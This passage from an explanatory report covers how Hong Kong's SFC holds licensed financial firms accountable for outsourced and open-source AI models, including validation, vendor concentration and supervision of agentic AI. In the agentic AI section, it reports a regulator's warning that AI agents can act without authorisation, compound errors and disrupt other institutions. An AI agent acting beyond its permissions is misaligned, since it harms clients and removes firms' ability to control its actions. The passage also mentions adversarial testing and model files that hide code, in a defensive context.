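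A firm can still ask its main vendor and its fallback vendor which model they run on and which cloud company hosts it, and prefer a fallback with a different model and host. It can also keep a plan that needs no AI, such as the telephone line for open orders. That plan doesn't depend on what other brokers do, so for critical operations it is probably worth more than a second vendor.

### The SFC's survey of large institutions

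The SFC's 2026 survey of 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates, published on 2 November, gives some idea of how deeply large firms have built these tools into their work. 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026) reports that 90% of the institutions had connected AI tools to their internal systems, and 90% were using frontier models for cyber defence or assessing them for it.

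All the percentages reported from the survey are multiples of five, which suggests that they are shares of the 20 institutions, not the 78 affiliates. If so, 90% means 18 institutions. The survey provides little information about small brokers, which may use fewer tools but have less choice of supplier.

The 90% figure for connection to internal systems is relevant to both supply-chain and continuity risk. A connected tool can expose more data if an attacker gets in, and its failure can stop more work. However, the figure does not measure how much access each tool has, and a tool that can search a document library is much less dangerous than one that can change client records. The institutions mainly used agentic AI to retrieve information, draft content, develop software and run operational workflows, and for some trading-related activities. An outage in a trading workflow is likely to need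 a faster response than one in drafting.

Neither 智通财经 nor 证券时报 reports how many of these tools came from outside vendors or how many vendors shared a model. The frontier-model finding suggests dependence on outside developers, since few financial institutions could build a frontier model themselves. If a firm runs its business tools and part of its cyber defence on one developer's model, it could lose both in the same outage.

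The SFC seems to have noticed the problem, since one of the four priorities it drew from the survey is to strengthen cybersecurity and operational resilience against new threats and dependencies from AI. 证券时报 reports that the SFC also wants to work with other regulators, the industry, technology suppliers and academics to fill gaps in infrastructure, knowledge and capability. Talking to suppliers directly could help with concentration in ways that checks by individual firms cannot.

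### Evidence from the United Kingdom

British regulators have published more about outside suppliers. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of the subject, run by the Bank of England with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). UK firms relied on outside suppliers more for their most important AI systems than for the rest. Wraight reports that third-party AI made up 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of all AI systems, up from 33%.

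These are UK figures, and Hong Kong's may differ. They count systems rather than firms, and the ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total. Only about 7% of all reported systems were high-materiality. The survey also covers more than language models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, accounted for 17% of uses.

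A high third-party share does not prove concentration, because firms could be buying from many suppliers. Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* reports that, in the 2024 survey of 118 firms, the top three providers accounted for 73% of cloud services, 44% of models and 33% of data services. By that measure, UK firms had more variety in models than in cloud computing. That variety may give less protection than it appears to, since one cloud company can host several developers' models and an outage there could stop all of them.

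UK firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Most (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Many would probably struggle to say whether their main tool and their fallback ran on the same model. Of the respondents, 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern at the time, and 63% did so when looking one to three years ahead.

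In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its services underpin the financial system, and financial regulators then oversee its resilience. The Treasury has designated four companies, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, and oversight was due to begin on 13 July 2026. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, explained that when thousands of firms share providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system." All four are cloud suppliers, so a company that only develops models stays outside the regime unless the Treasury designates it too. Financial firms still have to do their own due diligence and contingency planning.

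Neither of the SFC's circulars brings model developers under SFC supervision, but the SFC could still learn a good deal by asking every licensed firm which model and which cloud company each of its critical tools depends on. In the ten-broker example, the SFC would then have known about the shared model before it failed.

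## Why the licensed firm remains responsible, even for open-source models

A licensed corporation may hand certain functions, such as validating a model, to another company in its group, but it remains responsible for complying with the law and the SFC's rules. It also remains accountable for the model's output "regardless of the risk mitigation measures adopted", in the wording that ComplianceDirect reprinted. If a wrong answer reaches a client, the SFC will expect the firm to explain it, even if the firm bought the model from someone else, tested it well and had staff check the answers.

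The reasoning runs in three steps:

1. The SFC licenses the firm. A broker gets its licence by satisfying the SFC that it is fit to deal or advise, and it cannot lend that licence to a software vendor.
2. The firm owes the duties to clients. When a broker recommends a fund, the Code of Conduct requires the broker to make sure that the fund suits that client, whether an employee or a language model drafted the recommendation.
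3. The SFC addressed the circular to licensed corporations. A company that only supplies a model generally needs no SFC licence, so the circular affects it only through what licensed firms buy and the terms they ask for.

If responsibility moved with the work, a firm could shed its duties by outsourcing them to a company that the SFC does not supervise.

### Delegating to a group company

Suppose a bank's technology team in London validates a research assistant for the whole group, and the Hong Kong subsidiary relies on the result. The London team tested the tool in English on the annual reports of British companies, but the Hong Kong analysts ask questions in Chinese about companies listed in Hong Kong. Even if London tested the tool well, the results would be weak evidence of how it performs for these analysts, and the subsidiary would have to answer for the gap. It could ask London for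 a second test in Chinese or run one itself.

If the delegated work concerns a high-risk use, the subsidiary also needs enough management oversight and monitoring of its own deployment. Someone in Hong Kong therefore has to understand the test results well enough to challenge them. The SFC expects the responsible staff in business, risk, compliance and technology to have relevant competence in AI, data science, model risk and the business. Just filing head office's reports would not meet that standard. The subsidiary should also be able to stop using the tool in Hong Kong even if the rest of the group wants to keep it.

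The passage on delegation mentions only group companies. It does not forbid a firm from hiring an outside tester, but the firm would presumably remain just as responsible. A vendor's own test report is useful evidence, though the vendor wants to sell the product and may not know how the firm will use it.

### What discipline a firm and its managers could face

Under section 194 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, the SFC can discipline a licensed corporation that is guilty of misconduct or is no longer fit and proper. It can reprimand the firm, suspend or revoke its licence, and fine it up to HK$10 million or three times the profit made or loss avoided, whichever is greater. If a broker made a HK$5 million profit by selling funds that a faulty chatbot had recommended, the maximum fine would be HK$15 million.

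The same powers extend to responsible officers, the SFC-approved executives who supervise regulated activities, and to others involved in managing the firm. A manager can be guilty of misconduct if the firm's failing is attributable to their consent, connivance or neglect. Firms must also name a manager-in-charge for each core function, including information technology, risk management and compliance. Tanner De Witt's *SFC circular sets cybersecurity measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that senior management, including the manager-in-charge of information technology, remains ultimately responsible for cybersecurity risk. Freshfields adds that senior managers must have qualified people overseeing the procurement of outside models. A chief executive who let a sales team buy a chatbot without that oversight would struggle to defend the decision.

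A firm can be accountable for a model's output without being penalised for every wrong answer. Before imposing a penalty, the SFC must find misconduct or a lack of fitness and give the firm or manager a chance to be heard. The Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal can review the SFC's decision. Records of sensible testing would help a firm show that an error was not the result of carelessness, but the firm would still have to deal with the client who lost money.

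The 证券时报 and 智通财经 reports on the SFC's AI announcements of November 2026 do not mention any disciplinary case based on the circular. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, since neither report is about enforcement. A case could also be hard to recognise because the circular applies existing duties. The SFC could discipline a firm for breaching the Code's rules on care or suitability and cite the circular only as evidence of what the SFC had told firms to do.

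### Open-source models

An open-source model may have no provider to examine. Someone using a pseudonym might take a well-known model, train it further on financial news and post the result for anyone to download. A broker that downloads it cannot interview the author, ask for a security report or negotiate an indemnity.

The SFC excuses a firm from carrying out due diligence and monitoring on a model's provider if no provider is identifiable or if those steps are not practicable. The model must still meet the other applicable requirements, including those on development and management. The practicability condition matters because many open-source models come from large, well-known companies, which are identifiable but may have no obligations to their users and may ignore a small broker's questions. The broker should still read what the company has published about the model's training and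 known faults, since doing so is practicable.

A firm does not become a developer just by downloading a model. If it runs the model unchanged, probably only the management duties apply, as with a purchased product used as delivered. In practice, a model is seldom ready to use without additions, and most additions trigger the development duties too.

The firm also has to do security work that it might otherwise have expected from a vendor. The SFC wants periodic adversarial testing, as far as practicable, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal confidential information. Some model files can run hidden code when loaded, so the firm should check where they came from and open them first on an isolated machine. The firm may not hear about flaws that researchers discover later. The SFC's June 2026 warning about language models and existing security weaknesses covers open-source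 models too, according to Davis Polk.

A firm that keeps its own copy of an open-source model decides when the model changes, so it can keep running the version it tested. It can also run as many tests as it likes without a vendor's permission. But it usually cannot find out what data the author trained the model on, and it cannot tell whether the model is reliable by reading the numbers inside the file.

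### Who validates what in three cases

The 15-person broker could give its analysts a research assistant in three ways, and its share of the testing would grow with each.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can be expected to test | What the broker must validate |
|---|---|---|
| An off-the-shelf product on which the broker only adjusts settings | The vendor tests the product for customers in general | Whether the finished product suits its analysts, and whether security and data controls work |
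| A provider's model that the broker connects to its own documents | The developer tests the model by itself | The whole system, including the search for documents, access rights and final answers |
| An open-source model that a cloud company hosts | The cloud company tests its servers and security | The model itself and everything the broker adds to it |

In the first case, the broker has no development duties. But changing a setting, such as raising the temperature, could be a material change to the model's output, which would require the broker to validate the product again. The broker should therefore record the settings it tested and limit who can change them.

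In the second case, the provider's test results cover only part of the system. Suppose the software finds the right passage in the broker's documents for 95% of questions, and the model answers correctly 96% of the time when it has the right passage. If a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer, the system is right only 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%, of the time, though the provider could truthfully advertise 96%. To find the cause of an error, the broker can give the model the correct passage by hand and ask again. If the answer is then right, the fault is probably in the search, which the broker set up.

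The broker also has to check that an analyst cannot retrieve files meant only for the compliance officer. Because the broker is now doing development work, someone other than the people who connected the documents should approve the result, where practicable. In a firm of 15, the technology manager might build the system while the compliance officer chooses the test questions and marks the answers.

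In the third case, the cloud company is an outside provider even though it did not create the model. The broker can examine its security, reliability and contract terms in the usual way. But the cloud company may know no more than the broker about how the author trained the model, and its security certificate does not show whether the model reads a balance sheet correctly, so the broker must test that itself. The broker should also ask whether the cloud company can replace or withdraw the model, because a hosted copy may be less stable than one the broker keeps.

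A group company could do much of this testing in any of the three cases, but the broker would still have to decide whether the results justified using the tool.

### Is it fair to hold the firm to account?

A firm can reasonably object that it has to answer for a system it can neither inspect nor control. The developer chose the training data, can change the model overnight and could prevent some errors far more easily than thousands of customers could catch them. Yet the SFC can fine a small broker that uses the model but not the developer. Hong Kong firms seem to find accountability difficult in practice. 信報財經新聞 reported that 49% of financial institutions in the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research's study of agentic AI named accountability frameworks as a challenge. Enoch Fung of the institute said that staff who cannot explain a tool's output find it hard to take responsibility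 for it.

A firm may apply the circular's requirements in proportion to the risk and has to examine a provider's methods only as far as practicable, so the SFC does not ask a small broker to audit a large developer. The firm can also learn a lot about a model by studying its answers, even without access to its inner workings.

The firm chooses whether to use the model at all. Before deploying it, the firm's managers must be satisfied that it is fit for the particular purpose despite its limitations. This choice seems to be the most important reason for holding the firm responsible, because the firm picked the model and profits from it, while the client usually had no say.

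The circular only partly answers the objection. Testing misses rare errors. Suppose a retail broker's chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 questions. A test of 150 questions has only about a 1.5% chance of catching one, but at 900 questions a day, clients would receive such an answer about every 11 days. Refusing to deploy also puts a firm at a disadvantage when competitors are adopting the same tools. And if only licensed firms face discipline, the developer has less reason to fix a fault than if it shared the consequences.

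Part of that gap is a matter of general liability law, which the SFC does not write. In September 2026 the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, said that a cross-departmental group led by the Department of Justice would study who should be legally liable when AI products cause accidents (government news service, *人工智能發展與治理並重*, 2026). The group's work might eventually make it easier to recover losses from developers, but that would not by itself remove the licensed firm's duties to the SFC.

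### Telling the SFC about high-risk plans

A firm planning a high-risk use may have to notify the SFC. The Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules require firms to do so when their business, or the range of services they offer, changes significantly. The SFC also encourages firms to discuss high-risk plans with it as early as possible, preferably during business planning and development.

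Not every high-risk use will be a significant change. A broker that has only carried out clients' orders would probably have to notify the SFC if it launched a chatbot that recommends funds, because it would be offering a new type of service. A research house that uses a model to help draft the notes it already publishes may not be changing its services, even though the use is high-risk.

It can also be hard to tell whether a use is high-risk. DigiconAsia gives the example of a model that helps a firm structure an investment product. The work is internal, but a mistake could affect clients through the product. In cases like this, talking to the SFC early is most useful, before the firm signs a long contract with a vendor. The circular does not offer approval for doing so, and the firm would remain responsible for its plan even after discussing it with the SFC.

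### How agentic AI strains the rule

A firm can more easily take responsibility for a system that answers one question at a time than for one that takes 20 steps without stopping. Linklaters reports that in 2024 the SFC cautioned firms against relying too heavily on language models in agentic workflows, where it is typically difficult to build in enough human supervision and intervention. The warning stops short of a ban. It is not in the body of the circular, so it probably comes from the Appendix of risk factors.

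By late 2026 large firms were using such systems. In a speech on 30 October, the SFC's chairman, Kelvin Wong, called for "Accountable Intelligence" and restated that firms can delegate functions but cannot outsource responsibility. 证券时报 reported that he set three tests. The board and senior managers should know where the firm uses AI and what judgments it makes. People should keep effective control over major decisions, including those that affect clients' interests. Managers should also be able to explain to clients and regulators why the firm uses AI, how it manages the risks and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

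Financial Secretary Paul Chan took the same position on 2 November. He said AI agents may carry out tasks, but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution that deploys them, as Now 財經台 reported in *陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026).

The harder problem is how a person can supervise an agent in practice. Julia Leung said the same day that reviewing every intermediate step is impractical, and a rough calculation supports her. If an agent handles 300 tasks a day with 20 steps each, and a person needs one minute per step, checking them all takes 100 hours a day. Leaving the steps unchecked is also risky. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 82% of tasks will be free of errors. According to 金融界, Leung warned that agents can accumulate and amplify errors over several steps, act without authorisation and unintentionally disrupt other institutions.

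Leung proposed tying an agent's autonomy to the harm it could do. Firms could start by giving agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes and surveillance. An agent that sorts incoming documents could run largely by itself, because staff can move a misfiled document. One that sends orders to the market needs tighter limits, since the firm may be unable to undo a trade. A broker might let that agent gather prices and prepare orders, then have a person approve each order before it goes out. Approving 300 orders a day at one minute each would take five hours.

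In its survey announcement, the SFC said firms should set clear objectives, limit the data an agent can use and the actions it can take, and have effective ways to monitor it and intervene. 智通财经 reports that the SFC does not require a person to approve every output or action. This is broader than Leung's remark about intermediate steps, and it does not fit easily with the 2024 circular, under which a person should check the output of high-risk uses before it reaches the user. Until the SFC says otherwise, it is safer to read the announcement as describing the general approach and the circular as still governing advice to clients, which would make the two compatible. Even if a person checks the agent's final recommendation, they may not notice that it used the wrong client's income at an earlier step, so the agent should also show the main facts it relied on.

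A firm that buys an agent needs the vendor's help to do any of this. If the agent keeps no record of its steps or has no way to block particular actions, the firm cannot add proper supervision from outside. It would then have to restrict the agent to harmless work or not use it.

### The sandbox and the promised guidance

The SFC will issue Leung's promised guidance as needed, drawing on its survey and on trials in the GenA.I. Sandbox++. *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) adds that the guidance is meant to preserve human accountability and oversight throughout the workflow.

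In *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, Cheng (2026) reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners will test 36 uses, including risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience. The SFC could learn from these trials how often agents exceed their permissions and when a person can still usefully intervene. The survey is less suited to those questions because it mainly records what firms say they are doing. The technology partners should also help, since they can explain what controls a vendor can build. The results may be less informative about a small broker that buys a finished agent and has no engineers working alongside the vendor.

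The SFC does not appear to have published the guidance by early December 2026. The HKMA has issued a discussion paper on banks' use of agentic AI and launched Project SAGE, which explores safeguards for autonomous financial transactions (Cheng, 2026, *Know your agent*). A broker can borrow ideas from the banking regulator's work, but following it would not show that the broker had met the SFC's requirements.
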